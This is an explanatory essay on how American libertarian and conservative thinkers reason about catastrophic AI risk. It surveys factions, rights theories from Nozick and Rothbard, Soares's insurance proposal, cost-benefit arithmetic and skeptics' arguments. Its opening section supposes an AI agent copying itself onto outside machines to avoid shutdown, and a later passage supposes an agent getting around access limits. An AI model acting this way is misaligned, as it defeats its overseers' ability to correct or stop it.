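# How libertarians and conservatives reason about catastrophic AI risk

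## Who writes about AI risk on the American right, and from what principles?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death, or damage on a national scale or larger. On the American right, libertarians, defense hawks, religious conservatives and populists have argued about it since 2023. They disagree about whether the danger is real, and those who think it is real disagree about what a limited government may do. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as Anthropic's 2026 model Mythos.

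### The risks

Misuse is harm that people do by using an AI system as a weapon. For example, a man with a grudge and no training in biology might get step-by-step instructions from a model for making a pathogen. Loss of control is when an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. This could happen if a company told an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to keep a service running whatever happens, and the agent copied itself onto outside machines so that nobody could shut it down.

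Either kind of event could be catastrophic or existential. A cyberattack that cut power to half the United States for a month would be catastrophic. Thousands might die, but the country would rebuild. Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing power over its future. The clearest example is an engineered disease that leaves no survivors. The difference matters because free-market writers prefer lawsuits and insurance as remedies, and these work only if someone is left to collect.

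Loss of control has the least settled meaning of these terms. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety group Apollo Research, compared definitions from laws and research papers and found no agreement, even on whether people could regain control afterward. A bill by the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", which read literally covers a chatbot that ignores a rule about its tone. A statement by experts who met in Shanghai in 2025 reserves the term for systems outside anyone's control that pose catastrophic and existential risks. Stix and colleagues propose grading events by how badly they hurt people and how hard they are to interrupt. "Deviation" is harmful but easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control does great damage that people can still contain with great difficulty,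 and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. Conservatives who disagree about whether loss of control is science fiction or an everyday event may therefore have different grades in mind.

### Four groups

In The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*, Luke Nicastro divides the right into three camps: skeptics, techno-optimists and a large pro-business middle. That division works for politicians, but the people who write about catastrophic risk fit better into four groups, according to what each wants to protect first.

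Free-market writers are libertarians and classical liberals who presume against regulation. Many work at four Washington think tanks: the Cato Institute, the R Street Institute, the Competitive Enterprise Institute and the American Enterprise Institute (AEI). Adam Thierer of R Street has worked on technology policy for more than three decades and supplies much of the group's vocabulary. James Pethokoukis of AEI made a related case for faster progress in his book *The Conservative Futurist* (2023). Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official now at OpenAI, calls himself both a libertarian and a conservative.

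Silicon Valley's accelerationists, including the investors Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, are easy to confuse with this group because they want many of the same policies. But as The American Conservative notes, such techno-optimists tend to equate the interests of the biggest AI companies with America's. Free-market writers have their own reasons to distrust that view.

Federalists want power divided between the states and Washington, and they defend the states' share. They have no major think tank. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida is the best-known politician among them, and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described "states' rights and anti-Big Tech advocates clashing with libertarians" over a 2025 proposal to pause state AI laws. Some people hold the federalist position because it is useful for restraining AI. Joe Allen, who wrote *Dark Aeon*, a book against transhumanism,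 told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, that states can "throw sand in the gears" of harmful AI. People who value the states for this reason might lose interest in them if Washington began to restrain AI itself. By contrast, Swanson and Richards (2026) of the Heritage Foundation, a large conservative think tank, are thankful in *Technology and the Human Person* that the federal system distributes power, but they also warn that a patchwork of state laws would ruin America's competitive edge.

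National-security conservatives judge AI policy first by its effect on American power, especially relative to China. They include the Hudson Institute, the China specialists at AEI, and Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute. Mahmood told Mitchell that the country must hold "big tech elites" to account without regulating so heavily that it loses to China.

Populist and social conservatives start from families, workers, faith and human dignity. Hawley and Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, are the most vocal. Michael Toscano runs the technology program at the Institute for Family Studies, and Daniel Cochrane works on the same questions at Heritage. Cochrane thinks the dispute is about human nature, because people who think of humans as material and programmable will have a different idea of flourishing from people who think humans have souls. This group has mostly feared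 more immediate harms than extinction. Its complaints in Mitchell's January 2026 survey and The American Conservative's August 2026 survey are about jobs, chatbots that harm children, and the power of a few rich men.

The groups overlap a great deal. Hawley wants the government to test advanced AI for loss of control and also wants to ban trade in AI technology with China, which puts him in two groups. AEI has both free-market economists and China hawks. The Foundation for American Innovation has much of its influence in Washington because it can talk to everyone. Some organizations are hard to classify. The Alliance for a Better Future may be both socially conservative and pro-AI. Nicastro calls it socially conservative and quotes its adviser Brad Littlejohn on AI's harms to children and workers, while Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, lists it as a pro-AI ally of Andreessen's political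 network.

Nobody has a good count of the groups. Tim Estes, whose company sells AI tools for children's online safety, told Mitchell that populists, family advocates and security hawks make up "80% plus" of Trump's base, but he offered no survey. The American Conservative puts the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans in the pro-business middle, with weak convictions about AI. Both claims could be true, since Estes was describing voters and the magazine was describing officeholders.

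### The principles

Permissionless innovation is the rule that people may build and sell a new technology without asking first, and that society deals with harms as they appear. Under the precautionary principle, a technology must wait until somebody has shown it to be safe enough. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, Thierer calls this the "mother, may I" approach and blames it for killing off nuclear power, but he would accept some version of it when a harm is "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, and catastrophic". A harm has to meet all five conditions, and an extinction that nobody can show to be probable or near would fail two of them. Much of the quarrel between free-market writers and their critics is over whether such a risk should justify precaution anyway.

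Thierer's rule rests on a view of how societies learn. He borrows Virginia Postrel's distinction, from her book *The Future and Its Enemies*, between "dynamists", who accept an uncertain and messy future, and "stasists", who use law to fix in place either the present or a future they have chosen. In Digital Future Daily's *5 questions for Adam Thierer*, he recommends taking each day as it comes and letting trial and error work. People did make cars and aircraft safer this way, but the method requires that people survive their mistakes and can try again, so existential risk is a harder case for this principle than any ordinary accident.

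The economic argument for this outlook comes from Friedrich Hayek. In "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945), he argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among millions of people, that much of it is local and short-lived, and that prices pass it along in a way no planning board could copy. Applied to AI, this "knowledge problem" implies that an agency cannot know in advance which uses of a model will turn out valuable and which dangerous, so its rules will forbid some good uses and miss some bad ones. Swanson and Richards make a version of this point when they complain that states are proposing hundreds of laws for a technology that changes faster than any legislative cycle. The argument is weaker for catastrophes, because a disaster that has never happened leaves few prices to learn from, and the companies lack the missing knowledge too, since researchers describe their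 own models as black boxes.

Public choice theory adds a suspicion of motives. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), analyzed voters and officials as people who pursue their own interests, much as economists analyze buyers and sellers. George Stigler applied the idea to regulation in 1971. An industry has far more at stake in its regulator than any member of the public does, so it works harder to influence the rules and often gets rules that keep competitors out. Economists call this regulatory capture. Readers of Stigler therefore ask what the head of an AI company stands to gain by calling for regulation. Thierer sees capture in AI companies that want a "regulatory moat around their castle", and Andreessen claims that the Biden administration came close to leaving AI to two or three approved providers.

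Populists use the same idea for the opposite purpose. Bannon told Mitchell that the White House technology office is "basically captive to the tech ‘Broligarchs’". Whether or not he is right about that office, an industry that can capture a regulator can also capture the officials who decide whether to regulate it, so public choice theory does not by itself favor leaving AI companies unregulated.

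Even people who want a very small state usually allow it an army. The preamble to the US Constitution lists the "common defence" as one of its purposes, and Adam Smith named protection against foreign violence as the first duty of the sovereign. A libertarian's response to an AI catastrophe therefore depends largely on how they classify it. They can support government action against a foreign power or terrorist who attacks with the help of a model without compromising their principles, but they will look first to the courts if a private product fails.

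The duty of defense can also be an argument against AI companies. Anthropic's contract with the Department of War ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department insisted on being allowed every lawful use, then declared the company a supply-chain risk. Swanson and Richards cite the dispute as evidence that the administration is not offering a "libertarian free-for-all".

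Conservatives have distrusted projects to remake the world at least since Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), which defended inherited institutions against people who would redesign society from theory. An essay in City Journal makes this charge against post-liberals, conservatives who put virtue before freedom: they "do not conserve; they aspire to remake the world". It criticizes accelerationists almost as strongly, for praising invention and dismissing inherited wisdom. The essay draws on Frank Meyer's argument from the early 1960s that American conservatism rests on two impulses, one toward freedom and one toward virtue and order. AI strains the alliance between them. To a traditionalist, a machine that could replace workers, teachers and eventually human judgment looks like the biggest remaking project of all, and a world authority with the power to halt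 computing looks like another.

### Heritage's map of opinion

Swanson and Richards published their paper in June 2026 to describe the landscape before anyone legislated for it. They separate three questions that people tend to treat as one: how fast AI is advancing, whether the change is good, and how to handle safety. On speed, "deflationists" think recent progress is modest and may soon stall, while "inflationists" think it is revolutionary. Views on whether the change is good range from transhumanists, who hope to leave their bodies behind, to neo-Luddites, who see new technology as almost entirely bad. On safety, "effective altruists" fear existential harm and want aggressive intervention, while "accelerationists" think the benefits far outweigh the risks and that people can fight dangerous AI with good AI. Swanson and Richards favor "prudent inflationism", technology that serves human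 dignity, and "balanced, U.S.-sovereign safeguards", though this last phrase is broad enough to fit many different laws.

Separating these questions is useful because an answer to one does not settle the others. For example, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had called for a slowdown or for time to let safety measures catch up, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta played down the fear of runaway machines. All five are betting their companies on rapid progress and presumably think it will do good, but they differ about safety.

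The safety axis is the weakest part of the map. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members worry about AI. Swanson and Richards describe them as mostly "secular doomers" who look to governments and to bodies such as the United Nations. This description ties the belief that AI is dangerous to support for global governance, which leaves no obvious place for a churchgoing nationalist who fears AI but hates the idea of global governance. The label is also now used as a political attack. Nicastro (2026) writes in *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* that by September 2026 the White House and its allies were blaming effective altruists for all skepticism about unconstrained AI.

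Swanson and Richards say that few of these divisions track left and right, and the record in Congress mostly supports this. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is bipartisan, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes another bipartisan bill that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models. The article also describes a Washington gathering that featured both Bannon and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reports that the chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus was looking to libertarian Republicans for help against AI surveillance, and that a group led by the Tea Party veteran Amy Kremer was protesting against data centers that Trump champions.

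Left and right usually disagree about taxes, the size of government and public morals, and a person's views on those do not settle whether a machine will surpass its makers. The right's principles can lead to conflicting conclusions about AI risk, as the two uses of regulatory capture show. The subject is also so new that many politicians have not made up their minds.

That could change. Gage reports that among candidates backed by pro-safety money in the November 2026 midterms, the Democrats won and the Republicans mostly lost. But Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that year, so the result is poor evidence of voters' views on AI. Voters also opposed data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, though they may have been more concerned about their electricity bills than about catastrophe.

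### Chronology

- May 2023: Hundreds of AI scientists and executives sign a one-sentence warning about extinction.
- July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to drop a pause on state AI laws, as Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* recounts.
- December 2025: Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws.
- June 2026: Trump asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*.
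- September 2026: Jacob Coxon quits Anthropic, warning of extinction. Amodei urges a slowdown. Trump calls AI risk a "HOAX". House Speaker Mike Johnson prefers self-policing, while Hawley and Senate leader John Thune work on bills. On September 29 Trump announces a voluntary accord with companies on internal and external reviews.

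## Do individual rights forbid imposing a small risk of catastrophe?

Some libertarians favor permissionless innovation because they think it works best. Others favor it because of a moral theory, going back to John Locke, that people own their bodies and their property and may do anything that does not violate someone else's rights. This theory is easy to apply to punches and thefts but harder to apply to risk, because someone who endangers other people may end up hurting nobody.

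If imposing any risk on people without their consent violates their rights, then nobody may drive, because any driver might hit a pedestrian. If only actual harm violates rights, a company may take any risk until it causes harm. That is tolerable when the company can pay for the damage, such as a burned barn, but not when the harm is human extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate.

Peter Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, argued that Lockean rights are too strict about pollution and may be too lax about risks that never turn into damage. The strictness comes from treating every crossing of a person's boundary as a violation, even one that nobody intended or could foresee. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* points out that nobody could then light a fire without the consent of everyone its smoke might reach, because the smoke would carry a tiny risk of irritating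 their skin. Railton pointed out that the laxness should trouble anyone who thinks that rights express respect for persons. A man who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping stranger fails to respect the stranger even if the gun doesn't fire and nothing is damaged.

Defenders of these rights have not accepted the charge. A contributor to the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2018) argued that the paralysis comes from the critics' conception of self-ownership, not from self-ownership itself. But this still leaves the question of which risks people may impose.

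### Nozick's three options

Robert Nozick had tried to do this a decade before Railton, in chapter 4 of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the best-known philosophical defense of a minimal state. He asked why people may not cross each other's boundaries whenever they like, provided they pay full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off than before.

One of his reasons is fairness. If I take your car and pay you the least you would have accepted for it, I keep the whole gain from the exchange, which we would otherwise have divided by bargaining. Another is that money cannot make up for some injuries, so a rule that allows an act causing such an injury only with compensation forbids the act in practice.

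Nozick's most original reason for prohibiting some risky acts is fear. Suppose a man tells you and your neighbors that he may break your arms next month, and that he will pay $2,000 to anyone whose arm he breaks. You would all spend the month afraid. He could also pay his victims for their fear, but the people he never hurt would get nothing for theirs. Nozick concluded that the public has a legitimate interest in prohibiting such acts, even when every actual victim receives full payment. People would not be terrified to hear that someone might borrow their car without permission and compensate them, so this reason would not justify prohibiting that. The act must also threaten to cross someone's boundary, because otherwise people could forbid anything that frightened them.

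Nozick did not want to prohibit every act that crosses someone's boundaries without their consent. Sometimes nobody can identify the victim in advance or reach them to ask, and people who faced punishment for every accident would live in constant insecurity. He considered a rule that a risky act violates your rights if the probability of harm multiplied by its severity exceeds some fixed amount. He could not find the right amount, because natural-rights theorists hold that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, and a cutoff low enough to prohibit that theft would also prohibit almost any risk of death. He admitted that there was not yet a theory that showed which risks are permissible.

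This left three ways to treat a risky act. A society can prohibit it and punish anyone who does it, even if no harm results. It can permit the act if the person pays those who get hurt. It can also permit the act if the person pays everyone exposed to the danger, hurt or not.

Driving suits the second treatment. Nozick discussed the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let one another impose normal risks of death because each gains the same freedom in return. Frontier AI does not fit this bargain well, because a few companies impose the risk on about eight billion people, most of whom will never endanger the companies in return, although they may share in the benefits.

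Paying only the people who get hurt also fails when the harm is extinction. Nozick suggested that people could be compensated for their own deaths by selling a company, while they are alive, the right to whatever their killer would owe their estate. But no company would buy a claim that came due only after everyone was dead. The remaining options are to prohibit the risky activity or to pay everyone in advance.

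Nozick thought that people who prohibit a risky act must sometimes compensate the person they stop. In his view, they should compensate an epileptic whom they forbid to drive, because driving is an ordinary part of life and losing it puts him at a serious disadvantage. But a manufacturer whose neighbors stop him from using a dangerous process should get nothing, as long as he has other ways to earn a living. An AI company resembles the manufacturer more than the epileptic.

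### Rothbard's stricter rule

The economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted to abolish the state, allowed far less. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), he held that people may use force only against someone who has begun an overt act of physical invasion. Pointing a gun at someone counts as such an act, but owning a gun or making a vague threat about the future does not. He quoted the legal theorist Randy Barnett's condition that the act "must be more than 'risky'".

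Rothbard denied that this rule leaves people in more danger overall, because a law that lets me attack you on suspicion reduces my risk from you but increases your risk from me. He also thought risk was subjective, so that adding different people's risks into a "social risk" is meaningless. Neither argument is convincing when the risk is extinction. If the authorities wrongly stop a company from running a machine, the company loses money, but if they wrongly allow it, everyone may die. People can see which mistake is worse without an exact measure of risk.

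Rothbard's worry about power is more persuasive. In a 1977 reply to Nozick, he warned that once one person's fear of another's risky activities can justify force, "any tyranny becomes justified". A government that may act on remote dangers will find many to act on. But Rothbard's own rule also has trouble drawing lines. Econlib, an economics website, published the objection that people breathe carbon dioxide on one another all day. If Rothbard excuses this as trivial, a factory owner can ask him to excuse the factory's smoke as reasonable, and his rule provides no threshold for separating the two cases.

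In *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, the philosopher Jared Warren (2026) tries to repair Rothbard's position by separating acts that a reasonable person would judge to be the start of an attack from acts that merely make one more likely. An armed robber coming through your door is starting an attack, so you may use force against him, whereas known robbers meeting for pizza are only making one more likely. Warren refuses to define the difference by any level of probability. The distinction works for most crimes, but he concedes in a footnote that it would not obviously justify bans on drunk driving or "dangerous science experiments". Training a frontier model is probably closer to a dangerous experiment than to a burglary.

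Warren also discusses an exception for imminent catastrophe. In one example, Professor Evil has built a machine that will destroy reality when he presses a button. Natural-rights theorists disagree about whether such a case overrides rights, and Nozick declined to settle the question. Warren would allow people to kill a mad scientist to save the world. But the professor means harm and his machine is ready, whereas an AI company might sincerely expect to cure cancer, and people might not learn that its system was dangerous until they could no longer stop it. An exception limited to imminent catastrophe could therefore apply too late to prevent loss of control.

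### Soares and payment in advance

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of more powerful AI. In *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023), he argues that a libertarian can object to what AI companies are doing without giving up any libertarian principle.

Soares begins with a neighbor whose factory fills the air with lead dust and threatens your child's health. Many libertarians would say that the neighbor must pay for the damage. But people can cause more damage than they could ever pay for, so they need liability insurance. Soares calls taking such a risk without insurance "theft with extra steps", because the person who takes it keeps the gains if it goes well and leaves other people with the losses if it does not.

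People he talked to objected that an insurer would cover extinction for almost nothing, since it would never have to pay a claim. He answers that a developer should pay every person it endangers now, and must stop if it cannot afford to. This amounts to Nozick's third option, applied where the second is impossible. By the same reasoning, airlines would owe a very small sum to everyone who lives under a flight path.

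Soares does not expect anyone to set up such a scheme. As a last resort, he advocates a shutdown enforced by states, because the world has no other means of coordination. In his ideal world, companies that refuse to pay would lose the ability to trade with anyone else.

Readers raised several objections in the comments, including one about consent. A commenter said he would accept a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but not for any sum if he already had $50 million. If everyone must agree to the price, one rich person could block the project. If an official sets the price instead, the payment no longer buys consent. Barnett had already made this objection to Nozick, arguing that paying a price the owner has accepted makes an exchange permissible, but compensation does not make an aggression permissible.

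Others worried about who would decide what counts as a risk. The scheme would charge people for harm they had not yet caused, and one commenter feared this would give lawmakers discretion they could easily abuse. Another thought anyone who wanted to control other people could invent a harm, for example by claiming that gay sex causes hurricanes. A third replied that libertarians have always needed courts to rule on what causes what. That is true, but courts can rule more easily on lead dust, because doctors know what lead does to children.

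A company could also exploit a loophole. If it planned to keep 10% of the universe after building superintelligence and leave humanity the rest, it could offer humanity another 1% instead of paying for insurance. On paper, this offer would be worth far more than the roughly $100 billion a year that one commenter estimated the company would owe, but it would not make anyone safer.

Two more objections came from libertarian theory. One commenter quoted Rothbard's requirement that a threat be "palpable, immediate, and direct", and noted that his follower Walter Block considers both nuclear power and flights over houses legitimate. On this view the developer owes nothing, though the commenter took that as a reason to doubt the theory. Another commenter imagined AI systems that never attack anyone but outcompete humans at every job and gradually buy up everything until people have nothing left.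 Humanity would lose its future through voluntary trades, without anyone's rights being violated.

Soares agreed that the proposal was underspecified, but defended the narrower claim that risking other people's lives without being able to cover the loss is an indirect and probabilistic form of theft. This claim does not depend on any particular price, so the loophole and the holdout do not undermine it. Rothbard would deny that the developer has taken anything yet, and the narrower claim does not address that objection.

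### Posner's method and a worked example

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, started from costs and benefits instead of rights. Rothbard's 1982 article criticizes him for focusing on maximizing "social wealth". In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Posner considered a particle collider on Long Island that had a very remote chance of producing a kind of matter that would destroy the Earth. He valued the loss of humanity at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure, and supposed that the annual risk was 1 in 10 million. Multiplying the two gives an expected cost of $60 million a year to weigh against the value of the research.

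Suppose an AI project has expected gains of $2 trillion and a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 800,000 lives. At Posner's $600 trillion valuation of human extinction, the risk costs $60 billion, and the project easily passes a cost-benefit test. But American agencies usually value a life at $10 million or more when they write safety rules. At $10 million a life, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion, the risk costs $8 trillion, and the project fails. It breaks even at $2.5 million a life. These sums leave out future generations, and counting them would make the project look much worse.

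The company cannot compensate its victims after a catastrophe, so Nozick's principles allow others to prohibit the project unless the company pays everyone first. If each person would accept $1,000, or one ten-thousandth of $10 million, the company would owe $8 trillion, which it cannot pay. In this case, Nozick's approach and the stricter version of Posner's lead to the same conclusion.

The approaches give different answers if the expected gains are $20 trillion. Under cost-benefit analysis, the project should go ahead because the gains exceed the cost, even if the company's shareholders keep all the money. In discussing pollution, Nozick used a test much like Posner's, asking whether those who benefit from an activity would pay enough to cover its costs, but he added that they should then actually compensate the people who suffer. A stricter believer in rights would say that even compensation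 is not enough if one person refuses the $1,000. Rothbard's rule would let the company proceed in every version, including one with no gains at all, because it has not begun an attack on anyone.

### If people dispute the odds

Nobody can measure the chance that an AI project will kill everyone, and many free-market writers think the chance of losing control is close to zero. Suppose critics of the $2 trillion project put the risk at 1 in 10,000 and the company puts it at 1 in a million.

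Cost-benefit analysis can still work when people disagree somewhat about the risk. Posner suggested that when the probability is unknown, we can work backward to find the probability that a given decision implies. At $10 million a life, the project is worth doing only if the risk is below 1 in 40,000. People who disagree about the exact risk may still agree on whether it is below that threshold, but here they do not. If an official gives both estimates equal weight, the average is about 1 in 20,000 and the project fails the test. An average like this always leans toward the higher estimate, so a single alarmed expert can stop a project, which free-market writers have good reason to dislike.

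For a rights theorist, the answer depends on who bears the burden of proof. Rothbard wrote that the law should do nothing when it is unclear whether someone is committing aggression. He held that the accuser must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and that "mere probability" is not enough. Under this rule, an AI company would win whenever the risk was disputed. Nozick came closer to the opposite view in discussing people who punish wrongdoers privately. He held that others may stop them from using an unreliable method, or even one whose reliability nobody has established. If the same rule applied to AI, the company would have to show that its project was safe enough. Warren objects that this rule permits coercion over unknown risks as well as known ones.

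Rothbard borrowed his standard of proof from criminal trials, where a mistaken acquittal usually frees one guilty person. The standard is much harder to defend when a mistake could kill everyone, especially if the company would lose only time and money by waiting. But if nobody had to prove anything, anyone could halt a business by describing a terrible enough accident.

One of Soares's commenters proposed a middle position, using the example of a neighbor who builds a nuclear reactor at home. The neighbor means no harm, but a reasonable person might still judge the reactor dangerous enough to justify stopping it in self-defense. To avoid this, the neighbor could publish the safety plans and let in inspectors whom people trust because they have rejected bad projects before. If the neighbor refused, a reasonable person could treat the refusal as evidence of danger. The commenter admitted this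 would be harder for AI, because people agree much less about its dangers than about a reactor's.

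## Why do many free-market writers doubt loss of control?

Free-market writers who doubt loss of control say that nobody has shown it to be likely, and that history, economics and the way companies make money all give reasons to think it unlikely. Few of them say it is impossible. Some also worry about misuse, and grant that AI could help somebody make a biological weapon.

### Thierer's position since 2023

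These doubts developed in 2023, when open letters about extinction made front-page news. That June, in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) complained that critics of technology used the word "existential" too casually, even about social media. He wanted to reserve it for threats to humanity's survival and called the looser use a form of "threat inflation", stirring up more fear of a danger than a disinterested analysis would justify.

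He described killer robots as "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic" risks and accepted that they might justify some precautionary regulation. He thought superintelligence would be harder to regulate because computer code, unlike a drone, has no physical form for officials to track.

Thierer also quoted the main objection to his own approach, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that our approach to existential risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error". Thierer replied that precaution need not be the default either, since Bostrom himself thought that halting technology would mean ending invention almost everywhere. This is a good answer to someone who wants to halt everything, but Bostrom proposed slowing down the most dangerous technologies and speeding up the protective ones. Thierer's reply does not show that trial and error would work for the dangerous ones.

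Thierer's next major statement on the subject, *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), was more skeptical. It advised policymakers to act on "actual harms, not hypothetical ones". His conditions for precaution also vary. He used three to justify precaution against killer robots, but his R Street interview lists five, adding that the harm must be highly probable and immediate. A machine that might escape control in ten years could meet the three conditions but not all five.

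### Earlier panics

A technopanic is an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. According to Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, the fear rises, peaks and then fades as people get used to the technology and notice its benefits. They give the example of electricity, which caused a "massive panic" when companies first installed it. If politicians had acted on that fear, everyone would have been poorer. They also cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who in 1951 expected human life to end by the end of the century unless a single government took control of all the major weapons. Russell's essay also allowed for a collapse into barbarism, but neither disaster happened, and no single government took control of the weapons.

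They add that many people profit from fear. A Guardian editor reported that an article on the worst AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best. A company that calls its product dangerous is also advertising how powerful it is. Experts may also be less alarmed than they look. Two researchers interviewed early signers of the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development and found that most did not expect an apocalypse and were more worried about present problems.

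Writers still make this argument. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, published by Cato in November 2026, Schlott wrote that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and think, but that history is a helpful guide.

Some past fears of new technology were justified, so the historical record is less reassuring than it looks. New Yorkers feared electricity partly because it was killing people. In 1889 a crowd saw a live wire kill a lineman, John Feeks, above a Manhattan street, and the city responded by cutting down dangerous wires and forcing companies to put their lines underground. People came to accept electric power after it had been made safer. Other warnings, such as those about asbestos and leaded gasoline, were right.

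History also cannot contain a correct warning about extinction, because nobody would have survived to record it. And a record of false alarms, even a long one, cannot by itself make a risk negligible. Laplace's rule of succession shows why. If something has not happened in any of *n* trials, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next one at 1/(*n* + 2). After 20 false alarms, the chance that the next one is real would still be 1 in 22, and it would take 98 to bring the chance down to 1 in 100. The rule assumes that we know nothing except the record, and it treats all alarms as alike, so it is unsuitable for estimating the risk from AI.

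The nuclear example is also a problem for Thierer. In 2024 he and his coauthors argued that if people have managed weapons of mass destruction so far, they are much more likely to manage AI, which is not a weapon. But in 2023 he wrote that nobody can tell how much of the nuclear success was due to treaties and how much to the enormous cost of making the weapons, and that cost would not hold back software in the same way.

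The motives of people who spread fear are a reason to check a claim carefully, but they do not make it false. A company's warning might be marketing, though that explanation is less natural when its employees resign in protest or its chief executive calls for a slower pace. Foster (2026) reported in *AI leaders call for a slowdown* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic made such a call in September 2026.

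### Pascal's mugging

Insurers can price fire insurance because they know how often houses burn down. There is no such frequency, or base rate, for AI takeovers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are not free-market writers, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that forecasts of AI extinction are therefore little more than feelings expressed as numbers.

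In *Rules for Robots*, James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, objects to how people use such numbers. He borrows the idea of "Pascal's mugging" from Bostrom. In Bostrom's story, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back with a fantastic reward. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the mugger keeps raising the reward until its value, multiplied by the tiny chance that he is honest, exceeds the value of the wallet.

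Preventing extinction can serve as the reward. At $10 million a life, removing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction is worth $80 million. If we also count ten quadrillion people who might live in the future, it is worth $100 trillion, about as much as the world economy produces in a year. Anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could then demand any sum. Broughel would instead set the multiplication aside and ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work.

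He is right about one-in-a-billion risks, but most people who fear loss of control think the chance is far higher. The investor Jaan Tallinn said in 2023 that he had never met anyone at an AI lab who put the risk of "blowing up the planet" below 1%. People who work on AI safety may be unusually worried, so this is weak evidence that 1% is correct. Still, 1% is far more than one in a billion, and people insure their houses against smaller risks. The lack of a base rate doesn't help the skeptic much either, because without a way to measure the risk, he can't know that it is tiny.

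Broughel's demand for evidence is also hard to meet for something that can happen only once, and he partly admits this. He would wait for most AI risks to emerge before dealing with them, but he concedes that this may not work for existential ones. He hopes there will be "early signs of problems before an AI apocalypse". He would also accept legal restrictions on software likely to make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

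Broughel's framework still favors waiting. He lists eight scenarios, which differ in whether human-level AI is possible, how bad the risk is and whether people can prevent it at a reasonable cost. In four of them he recommends resilience, meaning that society grows richer and copes with problems through markets. In the other four, he thinks either resilience or prevention might be best. He never clearly favors prevention, even when the risk is existential and cheap to prevent, because restrictions on careful developers might help criminals or rogue states get ahead. That danger is real. Broughel concludes that resilience should be the default, but counting scenarios cannot show this, because one scenario may be far more likely or far worse than another. In two of the four scenarios where he recommends resilience, AI is harmless or impossible, and nobody disagrees about those.

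### Dispersed knowledge

When a reader asked Dean Ball why he was skeptical of existential risk, he gave a more Hayekian reason. He thinks that useful knowledge is spread very unevenly around the world and that AI will not change this. When he uses AI agents in his own work, he finds that missing data limits them more than a lack of intelligence. Even a brilliant system that does not know what is in a company's files, or what its suppliers are planning, lacks the kind of local knowledge that Hayek said central planners lack.

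He also expects customers to keep things this way. A chipmaker will not use an agent that might pass its secrets to a rival, so it will demand firm guarantees from the developer, and both companies will supervise what the agent can see. If every customer does the same, nobody will want to buy one all-knowing system, and people will have deliberately limited what each agent knows.

Finally, Ball thinks greater intelligence is very valuable but not infinitely so. A machine might reason far better than any human and still have to wait for an experiment to finish or a factory to deliver. Narayanan and Kapoor take a related view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the idea that it is like a separate species.

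These are good reasons to doubt that a machine could plan the whole economy or foresee everything its opponents might do. But a system could do catastrophic damage without either ability. It might only need to be very good at one thing, such as finding flaws in the software that runs power stations. Ball himself makes an exception for biology, where he finds it plausible that an AI could design a weapon capable of wiping out humanity, and he supports strong biosecurity for that reason. This exception makes the general difficulty of predicting the world less reassuring, because one such weapon would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

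Customers' demands for secrecy may not be enough, either. A contract can forbid an agent to look at a rival's files, but computer security has to enforce the ban, and a capable agent might get around it. Dispersed knowledge also makes defense harder. If thousands of companies each see only their own agents, none may notice a pattern that would be obvious to someone who could see them all.

Another reason for Ball's confidence is that alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, has progressed more than many researchers expected a decade ago. This reason depends on evidence about particular models, so test results can strengthen or weaken it.

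### Competing AI systems

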